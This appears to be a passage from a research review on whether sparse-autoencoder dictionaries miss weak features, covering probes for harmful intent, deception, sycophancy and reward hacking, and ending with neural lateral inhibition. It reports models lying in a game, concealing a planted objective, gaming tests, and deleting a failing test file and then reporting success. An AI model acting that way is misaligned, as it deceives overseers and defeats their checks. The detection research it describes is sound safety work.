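A linear probe on the raw activations is also an imperfect reference. In the earlier case of two rare features sharing one dimension, a ReLU can recover both almost completely, but Shi and colleagues show that any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A probe on the latents can therefore sometimes outperform one on the raw activations, because the latents have passed through a nonlinear step.

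None of the four probes isolates the effect of TopK dropping a latent because other latents score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "rank interference" in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. One could measure its effect on a concept by comparing how well a latent's score detects the concept before and after selection, but the two main probing studies don't report this comparison.

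### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published probing results for three of the four places, all except the residual. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled a harmful prompt as harmful even if it contained a successful jailbreak, which is text that gets around the model's refusals.

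The 4,046 training examples came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. Some harmful requests had jailbreaks added. Others became harmless because the prompt only asked how many words the request contained. A further 3,850 examples tested the probes out of distribution, using other datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

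The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The raw probe reached 1.0 on the training data and on held-out prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 out of distribution.

The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it also worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse out of distribution. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

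The probe on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than the raw probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower out of distribution, where it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the raw probe. Both probes had the same labels and number of inputs, so the difference must come from how the dictionary changed the activations.

That still doesn't prove the information was gone. Several directions may separate the training prompts equally well, and the reconstruction probe may have learned one that doesn't generalise. Training another probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help settle this. If it separated new prompts of that kind perfectly, that would show the information had survived.

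The dictionary's training data explains some of the gap. The original dictionary was trained on web text formatted as user prompts rather than on real conversations. Smith and colleagues trained it further on chat data that included the model's own replies, which significantly improved the best single latent and, they estimate, closed about half the gap to the raw probe. The loss in the reconstruction fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Neither adding the probe's own training prompts to the chat data nor resetting some latents so they could learn something new made a significant difference. If the dictionary had only lacked relevant examples or spare latents, these changes should have helped, although the experiment may have been too noisy to detect a small improvement.

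Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sparse probes failed, and suspect a mixture of them. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. Even if it is, the latents may represent those concepts badly, or important directions may be missing from the dictionary. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so that training a sparse probe does not favor the signal.

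The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionary, because the dictionary helped improve the raw probe it was compared with. One of the most predictive latents responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this imbalance made the raw probe more reliable too.

The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It called the probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify the change. It also cited other failures on practical tasks and known problems such as absorption. It still expected SAEs to help investigate puzzling model behaviour.

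### A hundred other concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes/no tasks such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They used mainly Gemma-2-9B and its public JumpReLU dictionaries. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the two picks' test scores. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

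They expected latents to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they tried four:

- training sets as small as two examples;
- classes making up as little as 5% of the examples;
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random;
- test texts that differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes did better on some datasets but gave no average improvement in any of the four conditions. Validation scores would be misleading with flipped labels or changed texts, so in those two conditions Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. The SAE probe did worse on average.

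A latent can perform worse than a raw probe even if the dictionary hasn't lost the information. For example, a latent for the phrase "living room" detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, and it didn't activate at all on the French phrase. Other latents may well represent the French phrase. If so, the dictionary has the information, and this latent is just narrower than its label.

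Another latent detected Italian topics with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The dictionary had captured the feature, but it was mislabelled, so an auditor searching the labels for "Italy" would not find it.

Probes on latents improved as L0 rose, while the number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Selection could cause this pattern by removing latents that the probe needs, but so could mixing at low L0.

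The main tests used only the last token of each prompt, which could miss a signal that peaks earlier. On 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the SAE probes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. These probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes on the last token. Their win rate dropped to 8.7% when the probes on raw activations could also use the whole prompt, by learning how to weight its tokens. Using the whole prompt helps, but most of the apparent advantage came from comparing against probes limited to the last token.

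### What the residual contains

If a dictionary loses a feature, the residual should contain it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the residual without looking for any particular concept. It fitted a matrix that predicts the residual from the activation, using dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual's entries, depending on the dictionary. A separate linear prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length.

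If a feature direction $w$ is orthogonal to everything in the dictionary, the residual always contains $(w \cdot x)\,w$. This term is a linear function of the activation, so a fixed matrix can predict it perfectly. If TopK drops a feature only when stronger ones are present, the missing amount also depends on those other features, and a fixed matrix can't fully predict it. Shrinkage would also produce predictable error, but Engels and colleagues found that their prediction pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation, so shrinkage explains only part of the predictable error.

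At a fixed L0, widening the dictionary reduced the predictable part of the error but left the unpredictable remainder about the same in the middle layers. Raising L0 reduced the remainder. We would expect both results if extra latents pick up unlearned features and extra active latents reduce selection losses. However, Engels and colleagues favour another explanation, that part of the activation isn't sparse and the dictionary adds errors of its own. When they chose the active latents with a more powerful algorithm, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% but the remainder barely changed. The number of active latents stayed the same, so this result doesn't rule out losses caused by limiting that number.

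To check for unlearned features, they trained new dictionaries on each part of one residual. The dictionary for the predictable part left 54% of its variance unexplained, against 59% for the remainder, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are small, so the remainder probably contains some ordinary features too. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's text predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so both parts affect the model. However, an average over ordinary text is a poor test for a weak signal that changes one kind of decision.

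Larger dictionaries also mostly struggled on the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation, not a measurement.

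"Dark matter" has become a common name for whatever dictionaries leave unexplained, but Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use it for three different quantities:

- **Activation variance.** Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35%.
- **Paths of influence.** Some studies trace how latents affect one another and the output, and add "error nodes" for whatever the dictionaries fail to reproduce. In one 18-layer model, 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes.
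- **Explained prompts.** Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku felt that these tracing methods gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

These figures can't be compared with each other, and none of them counts missing features. A dictionary could lose a weak feature completely without noticeably changing any of these figures. Shi and colleagues also point out that the 15% to 72% range gives every entry of the residual equal weight, regardless of how much that entry varies. The range is therefore not the share of the total error that a matrix can predict.

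### Dictionaries with random parts

Random directions can score well on probes, so a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has learned the concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting directions. They picked the single latent that best distinguished each concept. At an L0 of 225, this latent's accuracy was 70% with a random decoder, the same as in a fully trained dictionary, and 65% with a random encoder. Guessing would give 50%. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents, so some would match almost any concept by chance.

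A less strict version let the decoder directions move as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It scored close to the fully trained dictionary on most tests and explained 79% of the variance, compared with the trained dictionary's 85%. But these directions weren't very random, since the rule let training determine up to 36% of each one's squared length. A completely random decoder explained only 58% of the variance.

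Random dictionaries also do worse than trained ones on some harder tests. Shi and colleagues note that the gap grows when a probe can use five latents instead of one, which suggests that trained latents are more useful in combination. They also describe another study that edited a few latents to control which name GPT-2 predicts in a sentence, and in which a random decoder did markedly worse than a trained one.

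Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well dictionaries recover known features, using synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were far more common than others, four kinds of dictionary each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

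So the rule with the strictest competition on each input learned the most features in this experiment. All features had the same distribution of strengths, so the experiment is about rare features and doesn't test whether TopK would keep a weak feature.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that these negative results test SAEs on the wrong task. In probing, a researcher specifies the concept in advance and needs a good detector for it. Labels then make a probe the obvious choice, and a dictionary starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the activation. A dictionary is more useful when researchers don't yet know the concept and so can't label examples of it to train a probe, such as when they ask what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

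An auditor may want to check for a known concept, such as deception, and also to notice problems that nobody anticipated. Peng and colleagues' argument makes it reasonable to use a dictionary for the second task, but discovery also depends on the concept having a latent and on someone recognising it. A dictionary can therefore produce useful surprises and still be incomplete. Incompleteness matters less to a researcher looking for hypotheses than to an auditor who wants to conclude that nothing is wrong.

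Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised another objection to the DeepMind study. He argued that a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, even if the dictionary split activations perfectly into understandable latents. The experiment would then show that sparse classifiers have no special advantage, not that the dictionary is defective. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they became less sure that a probe using an optimal SAE should outperform an ordinary one.

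This objection applies to probes on a few latents but not to probes on the reconstruction. A perfect dictionary would rebuild the activations exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would do as well as the raw probe. The drop of 0.048 is therefore still evidence of a defect in the dictionary, although the dictionary may have made the right direction harder to find rather than erased it.

### What the labels contribute

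A probe trained on labels can use any direction in activation space, including directions that don't correspond to any single feature of the model. Suppose someone labels texts that mention either fruit or Tuesdays. A probe on the raw activations could do well by combining two features, but a good dictionary should have no latent for "fruit or Tuesday". If the people who wrote the datasets similarly combined several features under the label "harmful intent", the failure of any single latent to match the probe is weak evidence that the dictionary lost information.

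In the discussion that Marks joined, a reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people classify the prompt. That would at least tie the labels to the model's behaviour. Comparing probes on the model's activations with probes on the reconstruction could then show whether the dictionary had kept the information that predicts that behaviour. Researchers studying deception and sycophancy also have to decide whether they are testing the model's concept or people's.

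Shi and colleagues describe a study of a model trained on chess moves, which must track the board to predict legal moves. Linear probes scored 0.98 on properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 when each property had to match a single latent and 0.85 when several latents could contribute. Most of the information was therefore present but spread over several latents. Among more abstract strategy concepts, dictionaries did worst on those where probes also scored lowest, which suggests that dictionaries are especially bad at capturing concepts the model represents poorly.

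A probe can also learn errors in its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three language models, by majority vote, classified 25% of those labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did better than a raw probe trained on the original labels, because the probe had learned some of the labelling errors, while the dictionary was trained without labels.

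None of these probing studies measured how strong the concepts were in the activations, and even an AUROC of 0.999 could come from a weak signal with little noise. A more direct test would use the 113 datasets to measure, for each concept, the average difference in activations between the two classes as a share of the activation's length, and compare it with the accuracy lost in the reconstruction. If competition suppresses weak features, concepts with small differences should lose the most accuracy, and raising L0 should help them more than the others.

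## Have dictionaries missed deception or sycophancy in practice?

Latents labelled as deception have stayed inactive while models lied, so an auditor who relied on those labels would have missed the lies. But nobody has shown that competition between latents was the reason. The selection rule may have removed a real signal, but the labels may also have been misleading, or researchers may have averaged over so many tokens that a brief signal disappeared. A model may also have no single direction for deception, in which case no single latent could track it. Most of the published cases fit several of these explanations.

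### Silent latents in a lying game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested 38 language models in a social deduction game. A prepared transcript placed each model in the sixth round as the secret leader of one faction. The other players asked which side it was on, and an honest answer would probably have lost it the game. The rules forbade lying, but the next president could pardon a lie. Each model played between 2 and 30 trials, and all 38 lied at least once.

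The researchers then used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents to examine Gemma 2's activations while it lied. They picked latents by their automatic labels. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. However, an appendix lists the latents for betrayal and political falsehoods among those "consistently flagged", and the paper reports no activation rates that would resolve the discrepancy.

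Misleading labels seem the most natural explanation. An automatic label describes the texts on which a latent is most active, and a text about betrayal is different from an act of betrayal. One Gemma 2 speech presents the speaker as a Liberal who believes in open governance and transparency, and never mentions deceit. A latent for the topic of deception could match its label and still be inactive on that speech. The model may also not treat the speech as deceptive, since the prompt includes an instruction to play ruthlessly to win and bluffing is a normal part of such games.

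The study doesn't rule out the selection rule as a cause of the miss, because a weak score could have fallen below its latent's JumpReLU threshold. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't report scores below the threshold. They also didn't train a probe on the raw activations, which could have shown whether the lies shared a direction.

A second test used a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B made by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Turning more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, one at a time, almost never stopped the model from lying. This is weak evidence that the dictionary missed a deception signal, because suppressing those latents would change nothing if they were already inactive during the lies.

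The same paper also reports a success. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, then compared the latents for replies that made the trade with those for refusals. Without using the latents' labels, they found that the two groups formed separate clusters, and they conclude that unlabelled latents can reveal what labelled ones miss. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", and a reply that makes a trade obviously contains more of both than a refusal. The experiment also tested for illegal trading, which is different from lying about it.

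### Do the latents keep what a probe can read?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made the comparison that the lying game lacked. They trained the same kinds of probe on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B and on the latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents. The probes learned from 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The researchers then tested them on four other kinds of lie, in which the model

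- misled the user about whether it was a human or an AI;
- denied knowing the user's gender, which its training had taught it to keep secret;
- gave an answer it had earlier treated as wrong to a question about a hazardous subject;
- denied knowing something hazardous that it did know.

They also measured how well a probe could do if it was trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on. They asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and trained a probe on half of the activations. The table shows its AUROC scores on the other half, next to those of the ordinary logistic probes that had to transfer.

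| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, raw | Transferred probe, latents | Same-dataset probe, raw | Same-dataset probe, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| User's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The transferred probes are weak evidence about the dictionary, because a dictionary can't lose a signal that the raw probe never found. The raw probe did clearly better than guessing only on the human-or-AI lies, and the latents did equally well there. The same-dataset probes are more informative because they found a signal in all four cases. Switching to latents lowered the score by at most 0.03.

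This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can keep most of what a linear probe can read about deception. It doesn't show the same for TopK, which nobody tested here. The probes could also combine all 131,072 latents, so the information may be scattered over many latents with unrelated labels, where an auditor reading a list of latents would not notice it. A question about deception may also strengthen a faint signal just before the measurement.

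Some of the signal may also come from wording, since a reply that denies knowing something reads differently from one that admits it, whether or not the denial is a lie. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* describes a lie-detection competition in which a small model that only read the transcripts worked well on most forms of deception by much larger models. It had nearly reached the maximum score on one of the two validation sets before the competition got going. A probe or latent could therefore do well on such data by detecting only what is visible in the transcript.

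### Different lies, different directions

The score of 0.35 for hazardous knowledge is worse than guessing, so the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The reversal was stronger in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where the transferred probe scored 0.13 to 0.14 on these lies, depending on the layer, while the same-dataset probe scored 0.94 to 0.95. The information needed to detect these lies was therefore present, but the direction that marked ordinary lies tended to rank them below honest replies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways, but the probe may instead have learned a difference in style that is reversed in these replies.

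Supervised probes detect deception very well in some settings. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions or on simple role-play, then tested them in more realistic situations. Their forum summary gives AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers warn that the probe may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself, a problem the labelled latents share.

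Probes on smaller models did much worse when the kind of deception changed. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* trained probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using one of three deception datasets for each probe. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

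*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that probe results depend heavily on the pair of instructions used in training, and that probes aimed at particular deceptive behaviours did better. OpenTrain, a website that summarises research, reports that deception didn't form a statistically significant linear subspace in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. Probes with five or more dimensions could still detect it by combining features too weak to reach significance separately.

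If different lies use different directions, we shouldn't expect a single "deception" latent to cover them all, however well training and selection work. But poor transfer doesn't prove that there is no shared direction, because the probe may have learned a shortcut, as the harmful-intent probes may have done. Moustafa and colleagues' work on Mistral gives a stronger hint. They repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe. On the human-or-AI lies, AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, so the signal was apparently spread over several directions even for one kind of lie.

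All of these comparisons depend on how well the labels identify deception, because a false statement is a lie only if the model knows it is false. In work published on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic addresses this by asking a model a question neutrally, then asking it again under pressure. If the answers conflict, a second model judges whether the reply was deceptive.

### Hiding an objective

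Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies, and to conceal that it was doing so. In a blind auditing game in 2025, SAEs helped auditors find this planted objective. A public version of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, now comes with 3,573 pairs of replies in which one reply conceals the objective and the other reveals it.

In a 2026 test, 43 of the 65,536 latents in a dictionary for this model were significantly more active in the concealing replies. One responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to openings that praise the user's question. A model might use either to avoid a subject, but both are also ordinary features of the text. The latent for praise also separated the two groups in the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective, although the difference was half as large. So at least part of the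 signal came from how the replies were written.

The separation appeared only when the test averaged over the replies alone, without the rest of the conversation. This would be expected if averaging dilutes the signal, because both replies in a pair follow the same prompt. If the prompt makes up nine tenths of the tokens, including it shrinks the average difference between the replies to a tenth of its size, while conversations on different subjects still vary widely.

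Even the successful version could have missed a brief signal, because it averaged the activations before applying the dictionary. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 8 on five tokens of a 200-token reply and is absent from the others. Its average coefficient is 0.2, so a threshold of 1 would remove it. Applying the dictionary to each token before averaging would keep the latent active on all five.

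### Covering up mistakes

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a case where latents did track a cover-up. The model accidentally came across the correct answers to a task, then chose a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight" to avoid suspicion. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. When the model argued that its actions were unintentional, latents for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. The model had also written about how to avoid suspicion, so someone reading the transcript could have caught the cover-up without a dictionary.

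In another, more troubling case from the card, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. The model's fix broke a different test, so the model deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. A latent for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. But on about 10% of the tokens, an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, also indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge it. The model never wrote this thought down, and Anthropic found no latent for it.

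Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned the feature, though it was not small by ordinary standards. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the card, lists latents with numbers as high as 1,655,515, so the dictionary has more than 1.6 million latents if they are numbered consecutively. The feature could also have had a latent whose score was too low, or been spread over several latents with other labels.

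The verbalizer may also have been wrong. According to the prompt, most of the model's reward depended on passing the tests, so the verbalizer's description could have reflected that information rather than any active thought about a grader. In a related test from the same card, a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions. Anthropic didn't check whether thoughts about the grader changed what the model did, so we don't know whether the missing feature affected its behavior.

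Cases like this matter because developers already use latents to decide what to examine. Anthropic identified latents for reward hacking, deception and evaluation awareness and used them in its automated monitoring of training transcripts (*Section 4b* of the digest).

### Weak predictions from averaged latents

Latents related to evaluation awareness exist and affect behaviour, but predict it poorly. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares snapshots of the model from different stages of training. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, four latents became more active as training went on. Their labels were "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". None of these labels mentions evaluation, and Anthropic found the latents by looking for changes during training instead of searching the labels.

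Anthropic then checked whether these latents predicted what an earlier snapshot of the model would do. It drew ten replies to each of 100 tempting prompts and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens. The averages modestly predicted whether the model would say that the situation looked like a test. Among replies where it didn't say so, they predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Averages over the prompts alone predicted both less well.

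But directions linked to evaluation awareness can influence the model's decisions. When Anthropic suppressed some of them, the final model took misaligned actions on up to 8–9% of the prompts, compared with none before. An auditor who relied on the averages might therefore underestimate how much these directions matter.

Averaging over tokens could explain the weak predictions if the model recognises the test on only a few of them. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't report how well the latents' highest values predicted the outcome. It is equally possible that recognising a test has only a small effect on most replies. Competition is a less likely explanation for these latents, since they were active enough for Anthropic to see them grow during training.

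### Sycophancy

Dictionaries have had clearer successes with sycophancy, but these involve strong signals. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a question, then rewrite its answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They encoded the answers with a Goodfire dictionary that has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 91, and kept the latents whose average activity never fell from one rewrite to the next. A classifier using only these latents distinguished between the most sycophantic, original and most hostile answers with 98.3% accuracy. It did at least as well on three sets of new topics, where chance accuracy was one third.

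These answers were blatantly sycophantic. A language model rated them on a scale from −10 for extreme rejection to 10 for extreme sycophancy, and after two sycophantic rewrites the average was already 9.88. The original answers, which the study treats as neutral, averaged 6.04. So the classifier separated extreme flattery from the flattery already present in the original answers. Overt signs such as over-eagerness also rose sharply with each rewrite, while subtler ones changed less. A dictionary could pass this test and still miss mild sycophancy, which an auditor would be more likely to overlook.

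The study also shows that labels can be misleading. Some of the selected latents had reasonable labels, such as one for grandiose claims of power or authority, but another was labelled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities", and nobody searching for sycophancy would have chosen it. Bohacek and colleagues relabelled the latents using their own data. They didn't train a probe on the raw activations, so they can't say how much information about sycophancy the dictionary lost.

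A latent can also influence sycophancy without representing it. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that respond when a model is talking to someone rather than continuing a text. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening such a latent in the Gemma chat model raised its score for validating users in moral disputes from 0.50 to 0.81. The corresponding latent in the base model had no such effect.

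Sun and colleagues also tested how these latents affect a separate sycophancy latent in the chat models. Removing a latent for being in a conversation reduced the sycophancy latent's activity by 74% to 100% in three of four tests and raised it by 11% in the other. An auditor who searched only for "sycophancy" might find the sycophancy latent but miss the conversation latent that affects it. The auditor would then have failed to recognise the conversation latent's role, since the dictionary had found that latent and selection had kept it.

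### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing what the task was meant to measure, for example by copying a hidden answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max did this in 50% to 96% of attempts at three common tests for AI agents. This broad count includes cases where a model reasoned about hidden tests or reproduced a solution from memory.

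Goodfire found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by averaging the difference in activations between simple synthetic code examples. Its probes detected cases that a monitor reading the models' written reasoning had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data. The texts that most strongly activated the direction discussed cheating, such as one about computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Unlike the deception-labelled features in the lying game, the direction was also active when models cheated, so one direction can cover both a topic and the behaviour, at least for reward hacking.

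This weakens the idea that such behaviours are always too scattered for a single latent to track. It doesn't show that dictionaries miss reward hacking, because Goodfire read the signal directly from the activations. Passing the same activations through a dictionary and repeating the test would show how much of the signal the dictionary preserves.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, but few studies have made the measurement that would test it.

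| Explanation | Measurement needed | Studies that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Selection removed the signal | A latent's score before and after selection | None; Moustafa and colleagues show that little was lost overall in one JumpReLU dictionary |
| The label is misleading | Which latents predict the behaviour, whatever their labels | Bohacek and colleagues, for sycophancy |
| Averaging hid the signal | The same latents with different ways of combining tokens | The test of concealing and confessing replies |
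| There is no single direction | Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on another | Moustafa and colleagues; *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* |

The missing measurement is the most directly relevant to competition, and the probing studies in the previous section also left it out. It requires a dictionary whose latents compete on each token, but the lying game and the raw-versus-latent comparison both used JumpReLU dictionaries, whose latents do not. *Safety Dictionary Top-K* provides suitable dictionaries for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each dictionary has 65,536 latents and keeps 64 of them per token, and half of its training text came from a collection of safety-related conversations. The paper reports no test of these dictionaries on deception or sycophancy.

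Researchers could run these dictionaries on labelled lies and record every latent's score before selection. They could use half of the lies to find the latents whose scores best predict deception, regardless of how those latents are labelled, and use the other half to measure how often those latents scored above zero but missed the top 64. If that happened mostly on the deceptive tokens, and detection got worse after selection, competition would be the cause. If the scores failed to predict deception even before selection, while a probe on the raw activations succeeded, the cause would be what the dictionary had learned.

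## How do brains keep weak signals when neurons compete?

Neuroscientists routinely make the measurement missing from the dictionary studies. They record how neurons respond to a faint stimulus alone, then add a stronger stimulus and measure how much of the first response remains. Often very little remains, but the loss depends on which neurons compete and how much their signals have in common.

### Receptors that inhibit their neighbours

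The classic case of competition between neurons is the eye of the horseshoe crab. Each facet has a cluster of receptor cells that sends impulses along a single nerve fibre, and brighter light produces more impulses. Hartline (1967), in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, recalls that stray lights in the laboratory often slowed a receptor's firing instead of speeding it up, because neighbouring receptors that faced the lights more directly were inhibiting it. This is *lateral inhibition*, in which units at the same level reduce one another's activity. Cutting the nerve fibres between the facets stopped the inhibition.

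Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff measured the effect in pairs of receptors. In one pair, receptor A fired 53 impulses in a second and a half when it was lit alone and 43 when both were lit. Receptor B fell from 46 to 35. Each receptor's loss turned out to depend on how fast the other was actually firing:

$$r_A = e_A - K_{AB}\,(r_B - r^0_{AB})$$

Here $e_A$ is A's firing rate when lit alone, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rates when both are lit, and $K_{AB}$ is the strength of B's inhibition of A. B does not inhibit A until its rate exceeds the threshold $r^0_{AB}$. A second equation of the same form gives $r_B$. The two equations must be solved together because each receptor's firing changes the inhibition it receives from the other.

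The weaker receptor lost 24% of its impulses and the stronger one 19%, so the ratio of their firing rates grew from 1.15 to 1.23. Hartline considered this useful because it sharpens edges. But under the same equations, a large difference in brightness can silence the weaker receptor completely. Suppose $K$ is 0.2 in both directions and the thresholds are zero. A receptor firing 50 times a second lowers its neighbour's rate by 10 impulses a second, so a neighbour that would have fired 8 times a second stops firing.

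In the real eye, inhibition weakens and its threshold rises with distance. It also starts late, so it doesn't affect the first burst of impulses after a light comes on. Hartline describes the resulting picture as "not too grossly distorted". But inhibition by distance is a crude rule, because two receptors that are close together inhibit each other whether or not they are responding to the same thing.

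### Subtracting only what overlaps

In 2008, Christopher Rozell and colleagues described a network in which inhibition depends on what the units represent. Their *locally competitive algorithm* (LCA) finds a sparse code for an input $x$ when the feature directions $w_i$ are already known. Each unit has an internal level $u_i$, which behaves like a neuron's voltage, and an output $a_i$:

$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = w_i \cdot x - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, a_j$$

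The first term measures how well the input matches the unit's direction, and the second makes the level decay. The third subtracts the output of each other active unit, weighted by its overlap with this one. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the level changes. A unit has no output until its level exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. With a soft threshold, the output is $u_i - \lambda$, and the network settles on the same code that the L1 penalty gives, including the shrinkage. With a hard threshold, the output is $u_i$ itself, as in a JumpReLU dictionary whose latents all share one threshold.

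Suppose two features have strengths of 10 and 1, and the cosine between their directions is 0.6. Multiplying the input by each direction once gives a reading of $10 + 0.6 \times 1 = 10.6$ for the strong feature and $1 + 0.6 \times 10 = 7$ for the weak one. When the weak feature is absent, the strong feature's reading is 10 and the weak feature's is still 6.

The LCA keeps subtracting until the outputs stop changing. If we ignore the thresholds, the outputs then satisfy

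$$a_1 = 10.6 - 0.6\,a_2, \qquad a_2 = 7 - 0.6\,a_1$$

and the solution is 10 and 1. The same calculation with readings of 10 and 6 gives 10 and 0. This is an example of *explaining away*, which means lowering belief in one cause because another already accounts for the evidence. Wet grass suggests rain, but much less so to someone who knows that the sprinkler was on. Here the strong feature accounts for 6 of the 7, and the weak feature has to account for the rest.

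If the cosine is −0.6, the weak feature's first reading is $1 - 6 = -5$. A single pass through a ReLU would set this to zero and lose a feature that is present. In the LCA, a negative overlap makes the strong unit excite the weak one instead of inhibiting it. This adds 6 to the weak unit's level, which settles at 1, so the interaction recovers the weak signal.

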